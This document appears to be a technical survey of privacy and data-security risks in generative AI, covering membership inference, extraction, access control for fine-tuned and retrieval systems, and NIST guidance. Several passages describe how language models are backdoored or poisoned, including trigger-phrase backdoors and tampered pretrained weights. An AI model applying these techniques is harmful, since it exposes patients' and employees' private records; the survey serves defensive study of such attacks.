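# Data security risks of generative AI: membership inference, model inversion and leakage across text, images and audio

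## How generative models take in and hold data

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound and other content resembling the data its developers built it from. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes a trillion or more. Training sets the weights by working through a large collection of examples, and the weights can retain information about individual examples. Someone with a copy of the weights, or even just the ability to query the model, may therefore learn about data they were never allowed to read. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as a privacy compromise in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The agency adds that even if cryptography keeps the data secret throughout training, the finished model may still disclose some of it.

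Data enters a generative system during training and during use, when people type questions, upload files or speak to the model, or when connected software fetches documents for it. Many current systems handle several kinds of data, or modalities, at once. A single hospital visit, for example, can produce an image, a text and a sound recording about the same person.

### One patient record, stage by stage

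Suppose a patient has a chest CT scan. A radiologist dictates the findings, and speech-recognition software transcribes them into a written report. The hospital now holds the scan in its image archive, the recording in its dictation system and the report in the patient's electronic file.

A hospital may contribute its archive to a shared training set. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which several institutions process their records to make patients harder to identify and a developer trains a general medical model on the pooled result. For MedGemma 1.5, a model that takes medical images and text and answers in text, Google used 605,732 chest X-ray examinations with free-text reports from an Indian hospital system and 282,963 CT studies from a network of US clinics (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical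 Report*, 2026). Developers also use recorded speech. Google's *Model documentation* for MedASR, a speech-recognition model, lists about 5,000 hours of physicians' dictation paired with transcripts.

Preparing the data creates further copies of it. The developer cuts a scan into slices and resizes them. To save memory during training, the developer may also compute a numerical summary of each image in advance, as Google did for the first MedGemma. These summaries also need protection because they are derived from patient data.

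Training leaves a different kind of trace. An administrator cannot look up a patient's file in the weights, but the scan and the report have both changed them, often more than once. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 chest X-rays with reports that were used in three stages: tuning the model's image-processing component, further training the language model on images with text, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The second stage alone went through the medical data about five times. Such repetition makes memorization, the encoding of a specific record in the weights, more likely. Tonekaboni and colleagues also consider patients who withdraw consent after training, when the hospital can stop using their files but the files have already influenced the weights.

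A second hospital may download the model and continue training it on its own notes, a step called fine-tuning. These notes may still contain names and telephone numbers. If the patient has also been treated there, their record has influenced a second set of weights, this time with identifiers attached.

Neither round of training covers a report written yesterday, so developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents from a separate store when a user asks a question. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a component called the retriever computes the similarity between the question and each stored document, selects the closest ones and passes them to the language model along with the question. The store keeps the patient's report in readable form, usually with a numerical summary used for the comparison. Deleting the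 report from the store removes it from future searches but does not change the model's weights.

The clinician's question, or prompt, may itself contain a new scan or a paragraph from the file. After the system processes it, copies can remain in places unrelated to training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists prompt logs, caches and memory layers, which carry information from one session to the next, and notes that a guarantee covering only the weights does not protect them. Consumer chat products have the same exposure. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) traces how their data collection grew from text to audio, images and long documents.

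Finally, a model can reproduce its training data in its output. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a clinician, writing one patient's discharge note, accepts an automatic completion that contains another patient's name and a doctor's telephone number, both of which the model copied from a summary used in fine-tuning. The second patient's data is then in the first patient's chart, where nobody would think to look for it.

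### Token probabilities and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the values are positive and add up to one. Multiplying the successive token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, so *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences.

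Take the phrase "No pleural effusion", which means that there is no fluid around the lungs, and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities:

- "No" as the first token: 0.20
- "pleural" after "No": 0.10
- "effusion" after "No pleural": 0.90

The probability of the phrase is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.018. Developers work with the negative logarithm of each probability, which is near zero for a token the model predicted well and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The average over the tokens is the loss:

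loss = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

where T is the number of tokens. For the phrase above the three terms are 1.61, 2.30 and 0.11, and the loss is 1.34.

Training lowers this number. It repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, computes the loss on them, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Suppose that after several passes over the patient's report, the three probabilities have risen to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.95. The loss is now 0.88.

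Many membership tests, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training data, look for this drop in loss. But a phrase can also have a low loss because it is common. "No pleural effusion" appears in so many radiology reports that a model would give it a low loss even without having been trained on this patient's report. A low loss on an unusual combination of drugs and dates would be stronger evidence, because other reports would not make that combination predictable.

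### Images from captions

Diffusion models, the other large family of generative models, produce images, audio and video by turning noise into data. Developers train a text-to-image model on pictures paired with captions, such as a CT slice captioned "axial chest CT, small effusion on the left".

1. A compression network, the autoencoder, reduces the picture to a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The procedure adds random noise to the grid, in an amount that varies from step to step.
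3. The model receives the noisy grid, the noise level and a numerical representation of the caption, and predicts the noise.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps, using the caption to guide each prediction. The autoencoder then expands the result to full size. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes this design, in which the caption enters through layers that relate parts of the picture to parts of the text. A training picture tends to have a lower prediction error than a comparable new one, just as a training text tends to have a lower loss. Because the error depends on the noise drawn, an attacker has to average it over many draws.

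### Embeddings and the joining of modalities

The numerical summaries mentioned so far are called embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model uses to represent a text, image or sound. Training places embeddings of similar content close together, and software measures how close they are with a simple calculation, such as the cosine of the angle between two lists. This lets the retrieval store match a question with a relevant report even when the two share no words.

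A contrastive model extends the idea across modalities. It has one encoder network for images and another for text. If a training batch holds four scans and their four reports, the encoders produce eight embeddings, and comparing every scan with every report gives sixteen similarities. Training raises the four similarities that belong to true pairs and lowers the other twelve. Real batches hold thousands of pairs. After enough batches, the embedding of a scan lies near the embeddings of texts that describe it, even though the two encoders share no input. Developers have built sound-and-text versions on the same principle.

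CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this type, and *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that CLIP and the related model ALIGN became standard image components for later systems. Hospital data also enters at this stage. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) adapted an existing contrastive encoder using 760,409 CT and 256,197 MRI image-report pairs, then froze its weights while training the language model attached to it. Freezing the weights prevents further changes but does not undo the influence the pairs have already had on them.

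A vision-language model consists of such an encoder, a language model and a projector that connects them. The encoder turns a picture into embeddings, and the projector converts these into the format the language model uses for its own tokens. The software places the converted picture before the text of the question, and the language model continues the sequence one token at a time. In the two-stage recipe that *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes, developers first train only the projector, then train the projector and the language model together, with the same next-token loss in both stages. Pictures can take up many tokens. MedGemma 1.5, for example, accepts up to 85 slices of a scan at 256 tokens per slice, for a total of 21,760 tokens.

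An audio language model has the same three parts, with an encoder for sound. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of passing the sound to the language model. Some systems convert it to a limited set of discrete audio tokens, which can lose acoustic detail. Others pass on continuous features, which keep more of the tone and manner of speaking. The choice matters for the dictated note because a voice can disclose things about the speaker that the words do not. MedASR instead produces a transcript, which a developer can pass to MedGemma as ordinary text, so the language model never receives the voice.

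A few recent models have no separate encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B divides images into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and recordings into 40-millisecond windows, then turns each piece into a token with a single linear calculation. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this model the same recording while changing the accompanying text and picture. The model's internal representation of the sound hardly changed through the first 12 of its 48 layers and drifted only afterwards, so the early layers had in effect become an encoder. Gemma-4 12B can therefore still be described reasonably well in terms of encoders, though a single set of weights now does the work of what used to be separate components.

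### What an attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. NIST defines white-box more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The narrower definition is more useful for attacks that aim to discover the training data, since they assume the attacker doesn't already have it. NIST calls the range in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

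Attackers can get white-box access to some models without breaking in, because the model files are public. Google Research, for example, offers MedGemma 1.5, MedASR and their companion image encoder as free downloads. Anyone who has the files can compute the loss on any record, inspect the embeddings and run as many trials as their hardware permits, and no provider can see them do it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) instead covers black-box access, in which outsiders can reach models of patients' medical codes only through prompts. Some black-box services return token probabilities with the text, which is enough to calculate at least part of a loss, while others return only the text.

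### Error rates and AUC

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker guesses which it is. A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Most tests produce a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which a record counts as a member. A lower threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members.

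AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a test's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A membership inference test can have a high AUC and still be useless. For example, a test might score 1,000 reports from the training set and 1,000 from outside it, giving higher scores to reports with lower loss. Suppose fifty of the outside reports are boilerplate and score above every member, while the other 950 score below every member. A random member then outscores a random non-member 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. But at any false-positive rate under 5%, the test finds no members, because the fifty highest scores all belong to non-members. If the same test were applied to a city where 1,000 of a million patients were in the training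 data, a threshold low enough to catch those 1,000 would also flag 5% of the remaining 999,000, or 49,950 people. About 2% of everyone flagged would be members.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and applied a simple test that treats low loss as a sign of membership. On an even mix of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. It could reliably recognize only non-members, by their high loss. An attack that exposes one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest is worse for the people concerned, even though its AUC is barely above 0.5.

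For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. *ImpMIA (2025)* repeats the advice after finding that a later attack with a competitive AUC failed at low false-positive rates. On well-matched data, an AUC clearly above 0.5 is still evidence that the model treats members differently, even if nobody can yet confidently identify them.

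### The attacks side by side

Membership inference is one of several attacks with overlapping names. Extraction can mean getting a model to reproduce a training record, while NIST uses "model extraction" to mean stealing the model itself. Attribute inference also has two meanings. NIST uses it for an attack in which someone who knows part of a training record tries to infer a missing sensitive detail. Makhlouf and colleagues use it for a model deducing someone's age or occupation from text in the prompt, which doesn't involve a memorized record. The table uses NIST's definition.

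| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker wants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A candidate record, plus the model's outputs or weights | To know whether the record was in the training data | Correctly naming members at a low false-positive rate |
| Extraction | Outputs or weights, and sometimes the opening of a record | The training record itself | An output that matches a real training record exactly or nearly |
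| Model inversion | A known output, such as the label for one person, and often the weights | An input that explains the output, such as that person's face | A reconstruction that resembles the real training data |
| Attribute inference | Part of a training record, plus the model's outputs or weights | A missing sensitive detail | More correct answers than the known part alone would allow |
| Input recovery | An embedding, or an update computed during training | The text, image or sound behind it | A close match with the original |
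| Extraction from a prompt or retrieval store | Query access to a running application | Private material the application has received or fetched | An output that contains that material |

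## Confidentiality, integrity and availability in training and inference pipelines

Security engineers aim to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorized people learn the information. Integrity means that nobody alters it without permission and that users have good reason to trust it. Availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it. A generative system contains several assets, which can fail in different ways.

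| Asset | Confidentiality fails when | Integrity fails when | Availability fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | a contractor copies the scans and reports | someone swaps pictures or edits reports before training | ransomware locks the archive and the developer cannot retrain |
| Weights | an intruder copies the model file, or a user draws training data out through queries | a supplier ships a pretrained model with hidden behaviour | an administrator deletes the only copy |
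| Retrieval store | the retriever fetches a report the user may not open | an outsider plants a document that the retriever later selects | the search index fails and the model answers without current records |
| Prompts and their logs | a support engineer reads patients' details in a log | software inserts instructions the user never wrote | a flood of long prompts uses up the computing capacity |
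| Outputs | an answer contains another patient's telephone number | an attacker steers the model toward a false finding | answers arrive too late, or a filter blocks correct ones |

Conventional controls such as passwords and firewalls work well against the theft of a model file, because the intruder has to get past them. They do not stop a user who extracts training data by asking questions, because the system permits each question. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes both under "privacy", which researchers in this field tend to use instead of the traditional cybersecurity term "confidentiality".

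### Ten practices and the assets they protect

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) centers on ten practices for securing the data used in AI systems. The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 jointly with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is mainly about data, but several of the practices work equally well for a file of model weights.

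| Practice | What it involves | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Recording where data came from and every later change, in a signed log that nobody can rewrite | Integrity of datasets |
| 2. Integrity checks | Comparing cryptographic hashes before and after storage or transfer | Integrity of datasets, and of weight files |
| 3. Digital signatures | Signing the original data, and having whoever revises it sign the revision | Integrity of data for training and fine-tuning |
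| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Verifying every request, and processing sensitive data in isolated hardware | Datasets, weights and prompts during computation |
| 5. Classification and access control | Sorting data by sensitivity and limiting who can open it | Confidentiality of datasets, retrieval stores and outputs |
| 6. Encryption | Scrambling data in storage, in transit and during processing | Confidentiality of all five assets until someone decrypts them |
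| 7. Secure storage | Using devices with certified cryptographic components | Confidentiality of stored datasets, weights and logs |
| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Masking identities, adding calibrated noise, or training across sites without pooling the data | Individual records in datasets, and what the weights retain of them |
| 9. Secure deletion | Overwriting drives, or destroying their encryption keys, before reuse | Confidentiality of old datasets and copies |
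| 10. Ongoing risk assessment | Repeating the analysis as threats and systems change | The whole system |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If one pixel of a scan changes, the code changes too, so a developer who kept the original code can detect the alteration. But a hash cannot show that the file was accurate to begin with. If a hospital attaches the wrong report to a scan and then computes the hash, every later check will pass. A signature also identifies the person who approved the version, but it cannot show that the file was accurate either. Once someone discovers the mistake, the developer can use provenance records to trace the bad pair to its source and look for others from the same place.

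Some of the practices conflict. An append-only log protects integrity because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, but a patient who withdraws consent wants an entry removed. The agencies acknowledge that developers may need to delete old material from such a database. Developers can log only hashes and keep the records elsewhere, so that deleting a record leaves the log intact. This works for a scan but not for a telephone number, because anyone with the log can hash every possible number and look for the match.

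Secure deletion, as the agencies use the term, applies to drives and prevents someone from recovering files from discarded hardware. Removing a record's influence from a model's weights takes a separate procedure called unlearning. Data masking is done before training. If the developer replaces a patient's name in a file at that stage, the weights cannot retain the name from that file.

The ten practices are followed by three detailed chapters on risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is a gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate. All three chapters are mostly about whether an organization can trust its data and the resulting answers. The guidance mentions membership inference once, noting that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, protects against it but reduces accuracy. Model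 inversion gets a sentence and a footnote, which defines it broadly enough to include what the previous section called extraction. Four of the five countermeasures that follow (anomaly detection, data cleaning, secure pipelines and combining several models) mainly defend against poisoning. Only the fifth, anonymization, directly limits what a model could disclose. An organization could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still know little about what its model reveals to authorized users.

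### From permission to read to permission to query

The gap follows from how access control works, and a short argument makes it explicit:

1. Access control decides who may read a file.
2. Training on the file, or retrieving it, makes a model's output depend on what the file contains.
3. Anyone with permission to query the model sees its output, whether or not they may read the file.
4. Permission to query can therefore disclose what the file's own permissions would refuse.

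Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, make this argument from their experience at Microsoft. In their example, a company fine-tunes a model on internal documents that include pay policies. Bob, who does not work in human resources, can use the model but has no access to those documents. He may learn the policies by asking for them, or by accident while drafting something else, and a paraphrase discloses them as well as a word-for-word copy would.

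The weakest step in the argument is the one from dependence to disclosure. A hospital's annual count of infections depends on every patient's file, but the hospital publishes it because it reveals almost nothing about any one patient. If a model's answers depend equally weakly on a given radiology report, permission to query the model discloses very little about that report. The premises establish that a leak is possible, but measurement is needed to determine how often leaks happen and whose records they expose.

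This objection works better for personal records than for Bob's case. A pay policy may run through hundreds of documents, and a model can learn it as a general pattern even if it retains none of them. The company fine-tuned the model so that it would learn such patterns. Differential privacy helps less here than it does for one patient, because its guarantee weakens as the number of related records grows. Output filters can detect a credit card number, but as Bhatt and colleagues point out, they cannot determine whether an answer came from documents the user is not allowed to read.

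#### Should weights inherit a classification?

In practice 5 of the joint guidance, the NSA and its partners advise organizations to classify an AI system's output, in general, at the same level as the input data. This rule might close the gap, but the wording leaves open whether "input" includes training data. Suppose a nurse asks how the hospital calculates overtime, and the model has trained on personnel files. If "input" means only the nurse's question, the answer is unrestricted. The rule prevents the leak only if "input" includes the training data, in which case the answer is classified as a personnel file and the nurse is not allowed to see it.

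The second reading also determines how to classify the weights. Anyone who has the model file can generate any answer the model is capable of giving, so the file should be at least as restricted as those answers. The weights should therefore inherit the classification of the training data unless the developer has good evidence that, like the infection count, they disclose too little to matter.

When a model inherits the access restrictions of its training documents, fewer people may use it if those documents have different readers. Bhatt and colleagues state this rule strictly. A user u may query a fine-tuned model only if u may read every document in the fine-tuning data, or T ⊆ A(u), where T is the set of fine-tuning documents and A(u) is the set of documents u may read.

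| Documents | Number | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment protocols | 400 | Radiologists, nurses, billing staff, personnel staff |
| Radiology reports | 500 | Radiologists, nurses |
| Invoices | 60 | Billing staff |
| Personnel files | 40 | Personnel staff |

If the hospital trains the model on all four kinds of document, nobody is allowed to use it, because no group can read all four. Training only on the protocols lets everyone use the model, but it learns nothing from the reports. Training on both the protocols and the reports makes the model more useful, but billing and personnel staff are not allowed to use it.

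Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a problem in graph theory. They draw a line from each document to each group or person that may read it, then look for a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of readers in which every document connects to every reader. Any biclique gives a model that satisfies the rule. One way to choose among them is to pick the one with the most lines. The protocols alone give 400 × 4 = 1,600, while the protocols and reports together give 900 × 2 = 1,800, so the second option is chosen. Finding the largest biclique exactly is slow for a big company with dense permissions, so the Microsoft team uses a shortcut. For each distinct list of readers, it collects every document that all of them can open, then adds any other readers who can open all of those documents. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a service with which companies fine-tune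 models on their own data.

The rule can fail when permissions change, because an employee who moves to another department may lose access to a document the model has already been trained on. Access lists can also be wrong from the start. Finally, Bhatt and colleagues assume that fine-tuning begins with a model pretrained on public data. That assumption fails for a hospital that starts from a medical model if the developer trained it on records of other hospitals' patients, as Google did with MedGemma. Anyone can download MedGemma's weights, although few people could have read those records.

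The Decoder, drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes US Department of War discussions about letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities. Earlier arrangements allowed models to process such data but not to be trained on it. Company employees would see the data only with a security clearance. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worries less about public disclosure than about what happens if the whole department shares one model. Requiring clearances for engineers who read the training documents does not restrict which department staff can query the finished model.

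#### Separate models and separate stores

*DOMBA* (2024) describes training one model per access level as the basic way to avoid mixing permissions. It also proposes a cheaper design with two models. The developer divides the restricted documents between them by access level, and software combines the two models' token probabilities using an average that stays near the smaller value. Suppose a project's code name appears only in documents that trained the first model. The first model might give the name a probability of 0.6 where the second gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.3. The harmonic mean, which never exceeds twice the smaller value, is about 0.002, so the combined system would rarely produce the name. The protection depends on each secret appearing in only one model's training documents. If the code name also appeared in a memo used to train the second model, both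 probabilities could be high.

Retrieval is easier to control because the documents remain separate files with their own permissions. Software can check these permissions at each query, so changes take effect immediately. *Permit* (2026), which proposes building permissions into the model's internal computation, notes that developers often filter the retrieved documents or redact sensitive fields in the final answer. Filtering documents before the model receives them is safer, because the model may otherwise express their content in words that a redaction tool does not recognize.

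A filter that works correctly can still leak data if it checks only the requester's permissions. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the software may use documents that Alice can read but Bob cannot. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require that everyone in the exchange be allowed to read each retrieved document, unless Alice expressly consents to sharing it. In the notation above, the document must lie in both A(Alice) and A(Bob). Asking Alice to review the draft is not enough, because it can reveal a confidential figure without looking confidential. If the participants have no fine-tuned model in common, for example because Bob works for another company, the system must use a general public model.

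### Tampering that makes a model leak more

An integrity attack is usually meant to make a model give wrong answers. In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples, or tampers with the weights directly. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning of generative models under privacy as well as integrity, because tampering can also make a model disclose more.

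Membership tests look for the drop in loss that training on a record causes, but for many records this drop is too small to be conclusive. Someone who supplies part of the training data can enlarge the drop for a chosen record by adding examples that mislead the model about it. The model then predicts the record well only if it also trained on the record itself.

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made attacks on selected records 10 to 100 times more effective. They used models far smaller than today's, and their attacks included membership inference, inferring missing attributes and extracting text. An attacker who controlled half the data could make inferences about everyone else's records up to eight times more precisely, without selecting targets.

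These results matter for hospitals that pool their records. Secure multi-party computation, which the NSA and its partners recommend for training across several sites, uses cryptography to let participants train a joint model without showing each other their data. But it does not restrict which examples a hospital contributes, so a dishonest participant can poison the shared model and then query it for information about the others' patients. The confidentiality of each hospital's data therefore depends on the integrity of all the contributions.

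The supplier of a pretrained model can also be the attacker. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered a model's weights before handing it over for fine-tuning, so that the weights captured individual examples from the new data. The attacker could later reconstruct those examples from the fine-tuned model. A hospital that downloads a base model and trains it on its own notes would run this risk even if its own pipeline were secure. Checking the download's hash would confirm only that the file is the one the supplier published. The NSA and its partners advise organizations to ask model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This helps guard against carelessness, but a dishonest supplier could sign a false certificate, and the certificate would not cover changes made to the weights after training.

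How much of the training data an attacker must control depends on the attack. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

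The gibberish these backdoors produce is harmless, and the study did not test whether so few documents could increase leakage. Its results still undermine the assumption that a huge dataset is safe because an attacker can reach only a tiny fraction of it. The joint guidance, published a few months earlier, suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but twenty times more clean data did not help against backdoors like the ones in this study.

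Attackers can also reach the data without much difficulty. Large public image collections often consist of links and captions, while the pictures stay on other people's websites. If a site's domain registration lapses, the domain's next owner can replace the pictures. The NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could gain enough control to poison many such collections for about $1,000, and one collection of 700 million image-text pairs for as little as $60. They recommend that curators publish a hash of each picture with its link, so that anyone who downloads the collection can discard pictures that have changed. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots at predictable times. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, so that it includes false text before volunteers can correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia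 could be open to this attack. Randomizing the snapshot times and pausing edits before each snapshot would reduce the risk.

General web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. For these, the agencies suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder, but if the developer keeps all the copies, it creates a privacy risk because a model is more likely to memorize repeated material. The agencies also recommend removing duplicates, though they present this as a way to improve accuracy. A developer can do both by counting the copies first and then keeping only one, which preserves the benefit of the check without training on the same picture many times.

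### Availability and the price of protection

An attacker may need only an ordinary account to deny service to others. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which use black-box queries to make a model consume unusual amounts of energy or time. Models that accept images and recordings are more exposed to these attacks because one upload can turn into thousands of tokens. In a standard language model, each attention head compares every token with all the earlier ones. The 85-slice scan from the previous section, at 21,760 tokens, would require about 237 million comparisons per head, against about 5,000 for a 100-token question. Providers can limit the size and number of requests, but a limit low enough to stop abuse may also prevent a radiologist from submitting a large scan.

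An organization can also lose its model weights or training data. If it loses the weights of a fine-tuned model, it can train again from the data, at some expense. If it loses the dataset but keeps the weights, the model still works, so the loss may go unnoticed for months. The developer can then no longer retrain the model without the data of a patient who has withdrawn consent, or check whether a given record was in the training set. The ten practices do not include backups. Backups would solve much of this problem, but each is another copy to encrypt, guard and eventually delete. Encryption also adds a risk of data loss. Destroying the key is one of the recommended ways to delete data, and losing the key by accident has the same result.

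Many defences reduce availability by design. The NSA and its partners advise developers to check a dataset's certificate at the start of a training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. This is sensible, but it lets an attacker who can damage one signature halt training. A rule that accepts only pictures found on many websites would exclude most images of a rare disease. Strict permission rules can leave a fine-tuned model with very few users, or none, and differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate for everyone.

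A hospital cannot treat reduced availability as a secondary concern. If privacy defences make the approved assistant slow or cause it to refuse too often, clinicians may paste the same records into a consumer chat service, exposing the data the defences were meant to protect. Defences that work outside the model, such as masking names before training and checking permissions before retrieval, reduce availability less.

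### NIST's taxonomy and the unfinished control overlays

NIST has two projects that organize this material for practitioners, a taxonomy of attacks and a set of adapted controls. In the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI. They group attacks on each by whether the attacker aims to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, they add a misuse category, which covers attempts to get around developers' restrictions on harmful uses. Supply-chain attacks form another group for both kinds of system.

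For predictive AI, the privacy group has four entries: model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference and property inference, which means learning general facts about the training data. For generative AI it has nine, and only membership inference appears in both lists. Most of the additions arise because generative systems are used with private prompts, conversations and connected software. One of them is prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides the instructions the model should follow. It appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because attackers can use it for any of those goals.

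The taxonomy also pairs attacks with countermeasures. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. They add that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, so new attacks may defeat them.

NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on November 9, 2026 and is accepting comments until December 18. According to the agency's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer, and includes a new index of those attacks. The draft uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to make this change. Both terms refer to the same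 kind of technology.

The same order renamed the second project. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems, and an overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular use. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and developers. The overlays are optional, and organizations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

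Only the predictive overlay has any published detail so far, in an annotated outline from January (NIST, 2026). One of its sample controls comes close to addressing the problem of query access. The control is meant to prevent the loss of training data through use of the application, and it cites membership inference and reconstruction by their taxonomy numbers. Its proposed tests check whether an attacker can introduce data that helps to extract more. But it does not specify an acceptable error rate or amount of leakage. It is also not part of the baseline that the outline assumes organizations already have, so an organization that implements only the baseline would miss it.

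Other parts of the outline are clearly provisional. A control against denial of service reasonably covers the risk that a model exhausts its own resources by updating without limits, but the outline links it to the taxonomy's number for model extraction, although energy-latency attacks have their own number. Differential privacy appears only in a list of controls that NIST is considering.

NIST has not published the generative volume, NISTIR 8605B. It first aimed to publish a draft of the series' first use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the introductory and predictive volumes to between April and June 2026, with the others to follow. In early December 2026, the project's page still had only the August 2025 concept paper and the predictive outline. NIST says it plans to complete all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

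## Membership inference on language models

In the coin-flip game from the first section, a guesser has to tell whether a record belongs to the training set D, which the trainer draws at random from a larger population. The guesser may query the trained model and often knows what such records generally look like, but does not know D. A guesser who ignores the model will be right half the time, so one who reliably does better must have learned something from the model.

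This reasoning holds only if members and non-members come from the same population. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately crude counterexample in which a developer puts the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" in front of every training record. The guesser can then win almost every round without querying the model. Real test data contain subtler clues of the same kind, which account for many of the high scores in this field.

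The guesser already holds the record, so a successful attack reveals only that the record was in the training set D. How much that matters depends on how the trainer chose D. Suppose an HIV clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, and an insurer holds a copy of one applicant's referral letter. If the insurer learns that the letter was in the training data, it has in effect learned the applicant's diagnosis. If a general hospital had trained the model on all its letters, membership would show only that the applicant was once a patient there. Revealing that a Wikipedia article was in the training data of a model trained on most of the public web harms nobody. Membership in such a model can still be useful to know, since a copyright holder may want to prove that a work was used, and a researcher may want to check whether the training data included exam questions.

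### From shadow models to likelihood ratios

Researchers first studied the problem in genetics, in work that Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, date to 2008. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought it to machine learning. Their attack works on a model that the attacker can only query:

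1. The attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target, using data the attacker chose and therefore knows to be members.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with members and non-members, and labels the outputs accordingly.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and runs the classifier on the answer.

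Shokri and colleagues tested membership inference on classification models they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where membership is itself sensitive.

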